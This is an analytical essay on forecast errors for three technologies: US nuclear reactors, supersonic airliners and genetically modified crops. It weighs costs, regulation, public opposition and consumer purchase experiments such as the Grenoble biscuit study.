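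In *A reactor-level analysis of busbar costs for US nuclear plants, 1970–2005* (2007), Jonathan Koomey and Nathan Hultman calculated the cost of electricity from 99 reactors by spreading each one's construction, financing, fuel and running costs over the power it produced. The cost varied severalfold from plant to plant, with a long tail of very expensive ones. They did not estimate how much each cause contributed to this variation, but it matters for forecasting because a utility in 1975 could not know whether its reactor would be among the expensive ones, and that risk alone was a reason not to order.

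In *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (2016), Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus compared the costs of 349 reactors in seven countries. They used "overnight" cost, which excludes interest during construction. American costs fell at first, then rose steeply from the late 1960s. Costs rose more gently in France and fell in South Korea. They concluded that nuclear power has no built-in tendency to become more expensive, and that the rise in American costs reflected American conditions.

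Koomey, Hultman and Arnulf Grubler replied in 2017 that overnight cost hides the effect of delay, one of the main issues in dispute. The objection is strong. If a builder spends the money evenly and pays 8% interest, the interest adds about 28% to the overnight cost of a six-year project and about 68% to that of a twelve-year project. The slower plant costs 31% more in total, though the overnight costs are the same. Critics also doubted the Korean figures, which came from the industry and were not independently audited. The American and French trends still differ despite these objections, but the size of the difference is less certain.

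*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (2020), by Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues, breaks the cost of standard American designs into components and traces which ones grew. Between 1976 and 1987, more than half of the increase came from "soft" items outside the reactor hardware, such as supervising labour. In their model, the cost of the containment building, the thick shell around the reactor, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety regulation accounted for only part of that. On recent projects, labour productivity was up to 13 times lower than the industry had expected.

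This moves some of the blame from rules to construction practice, but it does not settle how much belongs to each. When a crew waits for an inspector, or pours concrete twice because of a late design change, the lost hours appear in the accounts as low productivity. Rules written before construction starts would cause less of this waiting and rework than rules that change halfway through. I would not trust any single percentage for regulation's share of reactor costs, and none of these studies estimates how many gigawatts went unbuilt because of higher costs.

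### Whether opposition came before the decline

Opponents of nuclear power won in court before the market for reactors declined. On 23 July 1971, in a case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, a federal court ruled that the Atomic Energy Commission had to weigh all of a reactor's environmental effects, such as heated cooling water, and not just radiation. The Commission's new chairman, James Schlesinger, decided not to appeal and rewrote the licensing procedure. According to Holl and colleagues, the ruling was a major cause of a large licensing backlog, though not the only one. Hearings on emergency cooling systems then ran for a year and a half and brought reactor safety to national attention.

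Utilities still ordered about 40 reactors in 1973, the most in any year, against an average of 23 a year from 1965 to 1973. In 1975 they ordered four. The Arab oil embargo, a recession and a year in which electricity use stopped growing came between those dates. Gielecki and Hewlett point out that slower growth in electricity use reduced the need for large new power stations of any kind. It is hard to attribute that slower growth to opponents of nuclear power.

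The mass protests came later. In June 1976 Californians voted by about two to one against a measure that would have restricted nuclear plants, although their legislature had just barred new ones until there was an approved way to dispose of the waste. Police arrested some 1,400 people at the Seabrook site in New Hampshire in 1977. The last order of the period came in 1978, so the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island on 28 March 1979 cannot have caused the collapse in orders.

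The accident and the earlier court cases could still affect reactors that utilities had already ordered. No reactor ordered between 1974 and 1978 was finished, and utilities also cancelled many older orders. New rules after the accident forced changes to plants in operation and under construction. Opposition therefore probably did more to raise the cost of existing projects than to cause the first wave of cancellations, which came when utilities had too many power stations on order.

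Public opposition led directly to the closure of some plants. Shoreham, on Long Island, was complete when New York State agreed to close it in 1989, after the county had refused to take part in evacuation planning. Californian voters closed Rancho Seco the same year, partly because it ran badly. Together the two plants had less than 2 GW of capacity, a tiny part of the 1,102 GW forecast error. The indirect effects of opposition, through rules, delay and waste disposal, are harder to count but were certainly larger. The planned opening of a national waste repository slipped from 1998 to 2003 and then to 2010, and the lack of one gave both utilities and legislators a reason to hold back.

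### France as a comparison

Local opponents of nuclear power in France had much less access to licensing decisions than Americans did, and so had fewer ways to stop a reactor. In 1974 Pierre Messmer's government launched a large programme through a single state-owned utility, which built long series of similar reactors to a design licensed from the American firm Westinghouse. There were protests, and a demonstrator died at Creys-Malville in 1977, but by 2000 nuclear power supplied about 77% of French electricity.

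Supplying 77% of American electricity from nuclear power in 2000 would have required about 380 GW of reactors, close to the 392 GW left after the 1,200 GW forecast is corrected for demand. The nuclear share that the Commission's forecast implied was therefore attainable in a large industrial country.

The difference between France and the United States cannot all be attributed to regulation and opposition. France had little coal, oil or gas of its own, while American utilities could burn cheap domestic coal. The French state could also borrow cheaply and take on risks that frightened private investors. French planners faced weak opposition but still overestimated demand. The 1974 plan envisaged about 170 reactors by 2000, and France had just under 60, though the later ones were larger.

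### The position in 2025–26

American policy favours building reactors again. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 required the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to work faster and charge some applicants less. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the commission to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months, and set a goal of 400 GW of nuclear capacity by 2050, about four times the existing amount. Electricity demand is also growing again, partly because of data centres, which face local opposition themselves.

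The goal is a target, not a deployment forecast. Adding 300 GW in 25 years requires completing 12 GW a year. Gielecki and Hewlett count 39 operable American reactors in 1973 and 111 in 1991, an average increase of four a year. If each reactor supplies about one gigawatt, the new goal requires adding them three times as fast, and for longer.

Faster licensing removes only one obstacle. The two newest large American reactors, at Vogtle in Georgia, received their licence in 2012 and had steady support from the state's regulators. They entered service in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late, and cost roughly $35 billion against an original estimate of about $14 billion. Much of the delay and extra cost came from unfinished designs, faulty work and the bankruptcy of Westinghouse, the main contractor.

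Public support for nuclear power has risen. In 2025 the Pew Research Center found that 59% of American adults favoured more nuclear power plants, up from 43% in 2020, and Gallup found 61% in favour of nuclear energy. These polls measure stated preferences about the country as a whole, but a developer needs consent for a particular site. Gielecki and Hewlett noted in 1994 that people who saw a future for nuclear power in the abstract were seldom willing to accept a plant nearby.

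## Supersonic airliners: market studies and sonic boom trials

The United States planned a supersonic airliner in the same years as its reactors. Again, one agency, the Federal Aviation Agency (FAA, renamed the Federal Aviation Administration in 1967), both promoted the technology and estimated its market. President Kennedy announced the programme in June 1963, seven months after Britain and France agreed to build Concorde. Congress ended it in March 1971, after the government had spent nearly $1 billion, and no American supersonic airliner flew. Concorde carried passengers from 1976 until 2003, but only British Airways and Air France bought it.

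Forecasters in the 1960s knew that supersonic flight over land might be banned, and their best-known totals already allowed for this. If those totals were wrong, most of the error must have come from something other than the FAA's 1973 ban, which people often blame.

### Why routes over land mattered

An aircraft flying faster than sound outruns the pressure waves it makes. The waves merge into a shock wave, which people on the ground hear as a bang, the sonic boom, after the aircraft has passed. The boom follows the aircraft for as long as it flies supersonically, across a strip of ground tens of miles wide. Powers and Power complained in *The Supersonic Transport*, an FAA paper from the late 1960s, that the public thought the boom happened only once, when an aircraft "broke the sound barrier". Engineers measure the boom by overpressure, the sudden rise in air pressure, in pounds per square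 foot (psf). Heavier aircraft make stronger booms, but the boom on the ground is weaker when the aircraft flies higher, which is one reason designers wanted supersonic airliners to cruise above 60,000 feet.

Supersonic airliners could avoid booms over land by slowing down, but then airlines lost the speed they had paid for. *The Supersonic Transport* (Chatham and Huddle, 1971), a study for Congress, compared aircraft by multiplying seats by speed, a rough measure of passenger-carrying capacity per hour. With the Boeing 707 as 1, the 747 scored 2.1 and Boeing's supersonic design scored 5.0, but only 1.7 when held below the speed of sound. Under a ban on booms over land, an airline flying the supersonic design from New York to Los Angeles would have paid nearly twice the price of a 747 for less capacity.

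### What the market studies assumed

Kennedy's proposal to Congress for a supersonic airliner named three things that could end the project: unsolved technical problems, poor economics, and sonic booms that disturbed the public too much. *The Supersonic Transport*, a chapter in *Advice and Dissent*, a book about scientists in politics, calls the list prophetic. The proposal limited the boom to 1.5 pounds per square foot (psf) in cruise and 2 psf during acceleration. It predicted scattered public reaction at 1.5 psf and probable reaction at 2 psf, particularly at night. The proposal also used market estimates from the Stanford Research Institute, which had concluded that a supersonic programme had no economic justification.

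At least one official study estimated the market both with and without restrictions on overland flight. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, chaired the president's committee on the project and set up a Pentagon task force to check the project's economics. *The Role of the Concorde Threat in the U.S. SST Program* (Horwitch, 1982) describes the task force's study of August 1965. If the sonic boom led to restricted routes, the task force expected airlines to buy only about 100 American aircraft by 1985, and Concorde to take about a quarter of those sales. If routes were unrestricted, it expected Concorde to offer little competition. The task force reasoned that the American aircraft needed a large supersonic market, which probably required routes with only moderate restrictions.

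Later studies were far more optimistic about sales in a restricted market. According to Chatham and Huddle, all the studies assumed that aircraft could not fly at boom-producing speeds over populated areas. Boeing's examined 142 international routes individually and assumed that the aircraft would slow down over land. The FAA expected airlines to buy 500 American supersonic airliners by 1990, Boeing expected 515, and Charles River Associates, a consultancy, expected 805. Earlier in its work, Charles River Associates had revised the method of a study by the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a non-profit that does research for the government.

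The *Advice and Dissent* chapter says instead that the FAA kept basing many of its market assessments on supersonic flight over land. Both accounts may be right, since the FAA could have published a cautious total while basing other plans on a more generous assumption. Powers and Power wrote of a potential of up to 1,200 aircraft, and thought that later, lighter versions with weaker booms would probably fly domestic routes. General Jewell Maxwell, who directed the programme, said in 1968 that people would come to accept the boom. The FAA seems to have assumed the ban in its calculations to be cautious, not because it expected the ban to last.

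The government expected to recover its investment of about $1.2 billion once the manufacturer had delivered 300 aircraft. The FAA's restricted forecast of 500 was comfortably above that number, while the Pentagon's forecast of 100 by 1985 was far short of it, although five more years of sales would have narrowed the gap.

The totals of 500 to 805 were conditional on a ban, and the rule arrived much as the studies had assumed, so the ban cannot explain why the forecasts failed. Congress's decision to cancel the aircraft complicates the comparison, but the same set of estimates also included 200 to 400 Concordes by 1990. Concorde was built, and its two airlines took 14. Foreign restrictions may have gone further than the forecasters expected, since governments reportedly prohibited nearly half of Concorde's planned routes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supersonic Passenger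 Flights* (2018). But the Concorde forecast already assumed restricted routes and was still at least 14 times too high, so its failure needs another explanation.

Operating cost is an obvious possible reason the market forecasts failed. In December 1970 the Department of Transportation, which was running the programme, put the operating cost of Boeing's design at 2.42 cents per seat-mile on a 2,644-mile flight, against 2.33 cents for a 747. It expected the supersonic aircraft to be slightly cheaper on a longer flight. Boeing concluded that airlines could make a reasonable profit without raising fares. The Office of Technology Assessment later reported in *Variables Affecting a Supersonic Transport Market* (1980) that designs from the same programme implied total operating costs 35% to 45% above those of equivalent subsonic aircraft. Nobody built any of these designs, so neither estimate was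 tested, but the market forecasts depended on operating costs close to the department's estimate.

Efforts to cut costs also made the boom worse. Boeing won the contract with a wing that swung back in flight, but the machinery proved too heavy. The FAA then had to choose between a less economical aircraft of the original size, a larger aircraft with a stronger boom, and cancellation. It chose the larger aircraft, which raised the design weight to 750,000 pounds, more than twice Kennedy's objective, and the expected boom to 2 psf in cruise and 3.5 psf during acceleration. "We are all-out for economics now and to hell with the boom," an anonymous official told the New York Times. The decision made a ban over land much harder to avoid.

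### The Oklahoma City trial

The FAA had already tested how people would react to sonic booms. In 1964 it had Air Force fighters fly supersonically over Oklahoma City, which had about 300,000 people, eight times a day. The pilots made 1,253 flights, which at that rate would take a little over five months. Powers and Power give the calculated overpressure as 1.5 to 2.0 pounds per square foot, while the *Advice and Dissent* chapter gives an average of 1.3. Engineers put instruments in 11 houses to measure the effect on the buildings. The National Opinion Research Center, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, interviewed almost 3,000 residents three times during the trial.

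At the end of the trial, 73% of the residents polled felt they could learn to tolerate booms of that strength during working hours. More than 15,000 people had complained. Almost 5,000 had filed damage claims, mostly for broken glass and cracked plaster, and the government eventually paid $218,000.

These answers are better evidence than an ordinary opinion poll, because the residents had lived with the booms before saying whether they could bear them. But they are still stated preferences, and the booms were milder than the airliner's would have been. Fighters are small, and the trial's booms averaged 1.3 psf, well below the 2 psf that Boeing's final design would have produced in cruise. The 73% figure does not cover booms at night. Powers and Power added that people in the trials knew the flights were coming.

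Tests on buildings were more reassuring. At the White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, engineers exposed houses, barracks and other structures to 680 successive booms of 5 psf and found no damage to material that had been sound beforehand. Yet booms of less than half that pressure led to thousands of damage claims. This may be partly because cities have old plaster and badly fitted windows that the tests excluded, and some residents may have noticed old cracks for the first time. An airline would have had to deal with the claims whatever their cause.

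### Why a tolerant majority did not settle the politics

Although 73% said they could tolerate the booms, 27% did not, which is about 81,000 people in a city of 300,000. Each flight would also have crossed many places. A strip 50 miles wide from New York to Los Angeles covers more than 120,000 square miles. Nearly everyone under the route would have heard the booms without benefiting from the faster travel. Those who hated the noise had a reason every day to write to Congress against it, while those who merely tolerated it had little reason to write in its defence.

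In March 1967 William Shurcliff and the Harvard biologist John Edsall founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom. Shurcliff had been an administrator in the wartime atomic bomb programme and later helped to run a particle accelerator at Harvard and MIT. He ran the league from his home in the evenings, and it grew to about 4,000 members. He sent press releases to some 200 newspapers and drew maps of the "bang zones" that would lie under regular routes. His handbook on the boom sold more than 100,000 copies.

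The project was unusually vulnerable to this kind of campaign because it depended on money from Congress. The League and its allies only had to win a budget vote to stop it, whereas stopping a privately financed aircraft would have required a regulation or a successful lawsuit.

Officials were also turning against the boom. In 1969 one of the review panels President Nixon had commissioned concluded that a very high percentage of those affected would find it intolerable. Nixon went ahead with the project anyway, but his transportation secretary promised that the aircraft would not fly supersonically over the United States. In April 1970 the FAA proposed a rule to make that promise binding. Chatham and Huddle say the proposal eased public concern about the boom somewhat.

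The concession did not save the aircraft. By then critics were also objecting to engine noise around airports, possible damage to the upper atmosphere, and public spending on a service that only some taxpayers would use. The Sierra Club, which opposed the aircraft, surveyed leading economists in 1970, and their objections included doubt that passengers would find the faster trip to Europe attractive. Congress was therefore voting on a subsidy as well as a nuisance, and it is impossible to know how it would have voted on a quiet aircraft that still needed the money.

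### What the order of events rules out

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 1970 | FAA proposes a ban on sonic booms over land |
| March 1971 | Congress ends funding for the American airliner |
| January 1973 | Pan American and TWA drop their options on Concorde |
| 27 April 1973 | The overland ban takes effect |
| October 1973 | The Arab oil embargo begins, and fuel prices rise sharply |

The oil shock came too late to explain the cancellation of the American project or the loss of Concorde's two most important American customers. It can explain only why the prospects for supersonic airliners did not recover afterwards. The ban also came after both decisions, but the expectation of it could still have influenced them. Airlines had known since at least 1970 that a ban was likely, and would have taken it into account when deciding whether to buy an aircraft that would fly for twenty years.

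### The ban or the fares

Dourado and Hammond (2016), in *Make America Boom Again*, argue that the ban stopped the industry from developing. They accept that Concorde was "an inevitable commercial failure" and blame governments for trying to build a large airliner first. In their view, a private firm would have started with a small business jet, sold it to people for whom price hardly mattered, and used the experience to build cheaper and quieter aircraft. The ban removed that first step. The business jet maker Gulfstream calculated that only 25% of flights by small civil aircraft were over water. In a survey, most operators put their chance of buying a supersonic business jet at zero if the ban remained and at 50% without it.

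Those answers did not commit the operators to anything, and several of the market studies that Dourado and Hammond collect came from companies that hoped to build such a jet. The studies predict sales of between 180 and 600 aircraft over ten or twenty years. A committee of the National Research Council, which had no aircraft to sell, estimated at least 200 over ten years and agreed that flight over land was essential. The ban probably prevented a supersonic business jet, or at least a serious attempt at one. It is less certain that cheap supersonic airliners would have followed, because that depends on how far the costs could have fallen.

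The Office of Technology Assessment's chapter is mostly about those costs. Doubling an aircraft's speed roughly doubles the passengers it can carry in a day, so the airline gets more from its crew and from the capital tied up in the aircraft, but not from its fuel. The Office thought an advanced supersonic airliner would burn 1.5 to 2 times as much fuel per seat-mile as a subsonic one. If fuel makes up a quarter of a subsonic airliner's costs, a supersonic one that burns twice as much but matches it on all other costs is 25% more expensive to run. If the price of fuel then doubles, the gap grows to 40%.

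*Variables Affecting a Supersonic Transport Market* also reproduces an estimate of how demand for supersonic flights between New York and Paris in 1995 might fall as fares rose. The estimate is based on how travellers had chosen between jets and propeller aircraft around 1960 and between Concorde and ordinary jets in the 1970s. About 80% of travellers would fly supersonic if the fare were 25% above the subsonic fare, and about 35% would if it were 75% above. The Office called such estimates imprecise, and it did not claim that high fares would certainly have made the American airliner of 1971 fail. On this estimate, an aircraft costing 40% more to run would still have attracted a good share of passengers.

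The number built also affects the fare, because manufacturers spread development costs over every aircraft they sell. In the Office's example, a 10% cut in fares from better technology raises sales from 100 aircraft to about 175, and the longer production run then helps to bring fares down from 1.5 times the subsonic level to 1.25 times. A ban on overland routes reduces sales, which makes each aircraft more expensive and reduces sales further. Some of the high cost the Office describes could therefore be an effect of the ban.

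Concorde helps to separate the two, because its airlines paid little for the aircraft. The British and French governments wrote off the development and capital costs, so fares did not have to recover them from a small production run. The transatlantic routes were also almost entirely over water, where the boom was legal. If cheap aircraft and open routes had been enough, Concorde should have made money there.

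Concorde made a profit only in some years. In its first five years, British Airways lost £10.4 million on it and Air France lost £36.7 million. The Congressional Research Service reports that the aircraft often flew less than half full after the novelty wore off, and that it reportedly burned almost three times as much fuel per passenger-mile as a subsonic aircraft. In 2003 a transatlantic return ticket cost £8,000, almost twice the first-class fare on a 747, and the flight saved about three and a half hours each way.

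The analysis behind the New York–Paris estimate suggests that business travellers would pay on average about 2.6 times their hourly income to save an hour of flying, and other travellers 1.3 times. Concorde's premium over first class was roughly $1,000 in 2017 dollars for each hour saved. At the business rate, that was worth paying for someone who earned about $400 an hour, or some $800,000 a year. London and New York had such people, but not enough to fill a large fleet.

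Ocean routes are an imperfect test of how supersonic airliners would have done without the ban. Airlines could have flown Concorde to more places, kept each aircraft in the air for more hours and spread their fixed costs further. A second generation might also have burned less fuel. But in the New York–Paris estimate, a supersonic aircraft attracts most of the passengers if its fares are only 25% higher, which suggests that a sufficiently economical one could have found customers on ocean routes despite the ban. Cost therefore looks like the more important obstacle for large airliners, though the ban was probably the more important one for business jets.

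### Lifting the ban

On 6 June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban on overland supersonic flight within 180 days and to replace it with a noise-based standard. Congress had already told the agency in 2018 to review the ban every two years from the end of 2020. The order did not itself change the regulation, so the FAA still had to publish a proposed rule and take comments. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), a free-market think tank, urged the FAA in its comments to base the rule on a flight's measurable effects rather than its speed.

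Two experimental aircraft take different approaches to the noise. On 28 January 2025 the XB-1, a small demonstrator built by the American company Boom, flew faster than sound over the Mojave Desert, and the company said that no audible boom reached the ground. When an aircraft flies only slightly faster than sound, the warmer air lower down can bend the shock wave upwards before it reaches the ground. Powers and Power described this effect, known as cut-off, in the 1960s and noted that booms near cut-off are especially sensitive to the weather. The X-59, which Lockheed Martin built for NASA, has a long, thin shape that spreads out the shock waves so that people hear a soft thump. It first flew on 28 October 2025, at subsonic speed. NASA plans to fly it over American communities and ask residents what they heard, much as the FAA did in Oklahoma City.

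Both aircraft flew about five years later than planned. In 2018 Boom planned to fly its demonstrator by the end of 2019 and deliver its first airliner as early as 2025. In 2016 NASA hoped to fly its quiet aircraft as soon as 2020. The ban may have made investors harder to find, but it did not directly cause these delays, because the FAA can authorise supersonic test flights.

The new market forecasts are larger than the old ones. A later IDA report lists manufacturers' projections of demand over ten years, which range from 300 aircraft for Aerion, a business jet company, to between 1,000 and 2,000 for Boom's airliner at $200 million each. Aerion closed in 2021 without building one. Critics cited in the report doubt that customers value the time saved as much as the companies expect. Supersonic flights also save less time on routes over land than they did across the Atlantic. The Congressional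 Research Service estimates that a supersonic flight from New York to Los Angeles would save about an hour, which at 2.6 times hourly income is worth $260 to a business traveller who earns $100 an hour.

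## Genetically modified crops: planting records and purchase experiments

A genetically modified (GM) crop is a plant whose genes scientists have altered in the laboratory, usually by inserting genes from another species. Large-scale planting began in 1996, and nearly all the area planted since then has been sown with crops that have one or both of two traits. One lets the crop survive a herbicide, so the farmer can spray the whole field and kill only the weeds. The other makes the plant produce a protein, originally from a soil bacterium, that kills certain insects. Both traits help farmers but make little difference to the products shoppers buy, such as oil and biscuits.

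GM crops are a better test of social forces than the supersonic airliner, because companies offered the same seeds in many countries within a few years and adoption ranged from almost complete to hardly any. Economists also tested consumer preference by selling GM food to ordinary people under controlled conditions, which they could not do with nuclear reactors.

### Forecasts and plantings

In 1986 the Office of Technology Assessment expected 70% or more of the largest American farms to adopt some of the coming biotechnologies and information technologies, compared with about 40% of medium-sized farms and 10% of small ones. That forecast was too low for GM seed. US Department of Agriculture figures show how quickly farmers switched to GM seed for the main crops.

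| Share of US crop area | 1997 | 2001 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herbicide-tolerant soya | 17% | 68% | 96% |
| Herbicide-tolerant cotton | 10% | 56% | 93% |
| Insect-resistant maize | 8% | 19% | 86% |

Adoption was so high that small farms must have taken part too. Farmers need no new machinery to plant genetically modified seed, which the forecast's broad category of "biotechnologies" may have obscured.

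The global area of GM crops grew from 1.7 million hectares in 1996 to about 190 million in 2019, according to ISAAA, which promotes biotech crops and counts their plantings. The United States, Brazil, Argentina, Canada and India had about 91% of the 2019 area. The European Union had about 112,000 hectares, less than 0.1% of the world total, and almost all of that was insect-resistant maize in Spain.

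Sales forecasts were too high. At the end of the 1990s ISAAA projected that the world market for GM seed would reach $8 billion in 2005 and $25 billion in 2010. It later reported actual figures of about $5.3 billion and $11.2 billion.

Europe directly accounts for little of the 2010 miss. The EU grew a little over 20 million hectares of maize, rapeseed and sugar beet, the European crops for which GM versions existed. Planting all of that land with GM seed at the world average of about $76 a hectare would have added some $1.6 billion in sales, or 12% of the $13.8 billion miss. Doubling the price per hectare raises this to about a quarter. The larger gap was probably in wheat and rice, which cover far more land than all GM crops combined and had almost no GM varieties on sale. Europe also had some influence on that gap, through trade.

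Some forecasters did take the opposition into account. In 1999 analysts at Deutsche Bank predicted in *GMOs Are Dead*, a report for investors, that GM grain would sell at a discount as buyers turned against it. The world's area of GM crops then grew nearly fivefold in twenty years. The analysts were right about the opposition in European supermarkets but overestimated how far it would spread, a fairly clear case of overcorrection.

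### Who refused

The EU stopped approving new GM crops in October 1998, though no law required the halt. Member governments voted on each application, and in June 1999 five of them, including France and Italy, declared that they would block approvals until the EU had stricter rules on labelling and tracing. The halt ended in May 2004, when the EU approved a GM sweetcorn for import. By then the EU required a label on food with GM ingredients, unless the GM content was accidental and below 0.9% of the ingredient.

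Some GM maize was already legal before the halt, and Spanish farmers grew it throughout. French farmers planted about 22,000 hectares in 2007, and the government banned it the next year. In 2015 the EU allowed member states to opt out of growing approved GM crops, and most did. Government decisions are enough to explain the limited cultivation in much of Europe, since farmers in at least two large countries bought the seed when it was legal.

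Farmers in Brazil wanted GM soya enough to plant it illegally. A court blocked the crop in 1998, but growers in the south smuggled in seed from Argentina. The government gave in and legalised the sale of the harvest in 2003.

Supermarkets and food manufacturers decided separately whether to sell GM food. In 1996 two British chains, Sainsbury's and Safeway, began selling purée made from GM tomatoes. It was prominently labelled as GM and was cheaper by weight than ordinary purée. Shoppers bought about 1.8 million cans. Sales fell after a scientist claimed on television in August 1998 that GM potatoes had harmed rats, and by 1999 the chains had withdrawn the purée and were removing GM ingredients from their own brands. Consumers were at least partly responsible for the withdrawal, though the same consumers had previously bought the purée with its GM label.

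Most European shoppers never had such a choice. Noussair, Robin and Ruffieux (2001) report in *Comportement des consommateurs face aux aliments «avec OGM» et «sans OGM»*, their French account of the main purchase experiment, that the food industry reorganised itself to supply GM-free products in response to the hostility people had expressed. With GM products off the shelves, researchers could not use sales to learn what people would have bought.

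Animal feed is the exception. The EU imports large quantities of GM soya for livestock, and farmers who use it need not label the meat, milk or eggs. In a European Commission survey of late 1999, 77% of Europeans said they would not buy eggs from hens raised on GM feed. Many of them must have bought such eggs since, but without a label their purchases don't show a preference either way.

The NewLeaf potato failed in the United States although regulators had approved it and some farmers liked it. The seed company Monsanto introduced it in the mid-1990s to resist the Colorado potato beetle, and at its peak it covered a few per cent of the country's potato land. Around 2000, McDonald's and other large buyers told their suppliers that they did not want GM potatoes. Processors stopped accepting them, and Monsanto withdrew the product in 2001. American consumers had not boycotted chips made from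 it, so the buyers were acting on fear of what consumers might do. The potato also faced strong competition from a new insecticide that came out at about the same time and worked well against the beetle. If buyers had not refused it, the potato would probably have survived, but it might not have spread as GM soya did.

Opposition to herbicide-tolerant wheat came from foreign buyers. The United States exports about half its wheat, and millers in Japan and Europe said they would refuse GM grain. Because elevators and ships mix the harvests of many farms, farmers who didn't grow GM wheat could lose customers too. Robert Wisner, an agricultural economist at Iowa State University, estimated in 2003 that introducing GM wheat could cut US exports of hard red spring wheat by 30–50% and its price by about a third. Monsanto shelved the wheat in May 2004, before American regulators had finished their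 review. The company also cited the shrinking area planted with spring wheat, which made the product less valuable.

Sugar beet shows the processors' role most clearly. American regulators had cleared a herbicide-tolerant beet by 1999, but sugar processors refused it because confectioners were nervous. The industry tried again with a new variety in 2008, and the processors accepted it. Within two years it made up about 95% of the crop. Farmers had wanted the trait all along, and shoppers did not noticeably react to the sugar, which is chemically the same. The delay of most of a decade came mainly from how firms expected consumers to react.

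### Selling biscuits in Grenoble

Economists had to create a market to find out how French consumers would respond to genetically modified food. Noussair, Robin and Ruffieux (2004) reported the best-known attempt in *Do Consumers Really Refuse To Buy Genetically Modified Food?* Their 2001 French paper describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail.

In July 2000, researchers made about two thousand telephone calls to recruit 97 people in Grenoble, chosen to match the make-up of urban French consumers. The callers said only that the research was about eating habits. Each participant received 150 francs and could spend it on four kinds of industrially made biscuit.

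Participants wrote down the most they would pay for each product, and the experimenter then drew a price at random. Anyone who had offered more than that price had to buy at the drawn price, and everyone else bought nothing. The best strategy was to offer honestly, because the offer determined whether a person bought but not the price paid. The organisers had participants practise until their offers came within 5% of the best strategy.

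Participants made offers in five rounds and received more information before each new one. In the first round, they tasted the biscuits without being told anything about them. Before the second, they learned that one product contained GM ingredients and that another did not. Before the later rounds, they were told about the permitted traces of GM material in the other two products, then given a four-page factual leaflet, and finally told the brand names. A draw at the end selected one round to count, so any offer could lead to a real purchase.

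The average offer for the GM biscuits fell from 17.1 francs to 10.7 when people learned what was in them. The average offer for the GM-free product rose by about 8%. Of those who had wanted the GM biscuits at the first tasting, 35% now refused them at any price, 42% offered less than before, and 23% offered the same or more. The leaflet raised offers for the GM biscuits by about 5%, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

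Ruffieux (2005), in *Consumer Behaviours When Confronted with GMOs in Food*, compares these results with the team's own opinion surveys. In the surveys, 89% of French respondents opposed GM ingredients in their food, 79% wanted them banned, and about 92% said they would refuse GM chips or tomatoes. The surveys appear to have overstated refusal by more than a factor of two.

Part of this gap comes from comparing different things. Together, the 35% who refused and the 42% who offered less make 77% who valued the biscuits less for being GM, not far from the 89% who said they were opposed. The survey was roughly right about which way people leaned but did not measure how strongly. Many opponents would still buy at a discount of about a quarter.

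These numbers also suggest that a supermarket manager who trusted the experiment over the polls would still have had good reason to drop the GM version of a product. Soya is a small part of the price of a biscuit, and GM seed lowered the cost of soya only slightly, so a shop could not have offered a discount close to 25%. At nearly equal prices, most of the 77% would presumably have picked a GM-free packet.

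The 35% estimate comes from 82 people, so the true share could be anywhere from about 26% to 46%. Participants made at most one purchase, with money they had just been given. Noussair and colleagues also warn that people in experiments tend to stay consistent with their earlier choices, so the leaflet might have had more effect on people who read it before making any offers.

### What other purchase studies add

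*A Meta-Analysis of Genetically Modified Food Valuation Studies* (Lusk, Jamal and colleagues, 2005) combined 25 studies containing 57 estimates of how much more people would pay for non-GM food. The premiums ran from −67%, where people preferred the GM product, to 784%. The average was 42%, or 23% after the analysts gave larger samples more weight and removed the most extreme estimate.

That extreme estimate also comes from an experiment with biscuits in Grenoble. Purdue University's *United States and European Consumer Demand for Genetically Modified Food* describes sessions that researchers from Purdue and the University of Reading held there with 98 shoppers in 2002. They asked how much people would have to be paid to accept the GM product, whereas Noussair and colleagues had asked how much people would pay to buy it. Both experiments used real money and the same sort of food, but the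 Purdue and Reading sessions gave a premium of 784% and Noussair's gave 51%. People can demand any amount to accept a product but cannot offer less than zero to buy it, so a few determined refusers can push the average payment demanded very high.

Lusk and colleagues used regression to separate the effects of method, place and product on the premium for non-GM food. The figures below come from their preferred version of the regression and are changes in that premium, in percentage points.

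| Feature of the study | Change in premium |
|---|---|
| Real purchase instead of a hypothetical one | −40 |
| Face to face instead of by post or telephone | +62 |
| Grocery shoppers instead of a random sample | −73 |
| Europeans instead of Americans | +29 |
| GM product offers the consumer a benefit | −49 |

Subtracting the first row's 40 points from a poll result would be a mistake, although people often quote that row as the gap between what consumers say and what they do. Researchers have to run auctions face to face, which adds 62 points, so the model predicts a premium 22 points higher in a laboratory auction than in a postal survey about an imaginary purchase. With so few studies, the two effects are hard to separate. When Lusk and colleagues checked how much their results depended on single estimates, the effects in the first three rows became only marginally significant, although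 their signs never changed.

For an ordinary processed food sold face to face for real money, the model gives a premium for the non-GM version of 26% among Americans and, by the same calculation, 55% among Europeans. If the GM product is more nutritious or keeps longer, the premium falls to −23% among Americans and about 6% among Europeans. That would suggest the industry made an unlucky choice of first product, because shoppers could not see its benefits. However, the evidence for the last row is thin, because only one study of a product with a consumer benefit, on pork sandwiches, involved real purchases.

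*The Dispersion and Development of Consumer Preferences for Genetically Modified Food* (Dannenberg, 2009) is a larger review, covering 51 studies and 114 estimates. It also found that how people were asked affected their answers much more than who they were. Preferences in different regions moved further apart over time, so a forecaster who applied an estimate from one continent to another would have been misled.

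Labels affect purchases only if people read them. In another Grenoble experiment, Noussair and his colleagues found that participants generally did not notice GM content disclosed in products' ingredient lists. CORDIS's *Are European consumers really bothered about GM foods* reports that 37 organisations, from Monsanto to Greenpeace, supported this work, so neither side could easily dismiss it as the other's. *GMO Food Labels Do Not Affect College Student Food Selection* found that labels made no difference to the choices of 434 American students, although many of them disliked GM food. A small-print label therefore posed a modest risk to a manufacturer until a campaign group drew attention to it.

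Some firms feared that a conspicuous label would itself alarm people. Vermont provided a test in July 2016, when it became the only American state to enforce mandatory labels. *Mandatory labels can improve attitudes toward genetically engineered food* (Kolodinsky and Lusk, 2018) compared the change in opposition there with the national change, which removes any trend common to both. Opposition in Vermont fell by 19% relative to the national trend.

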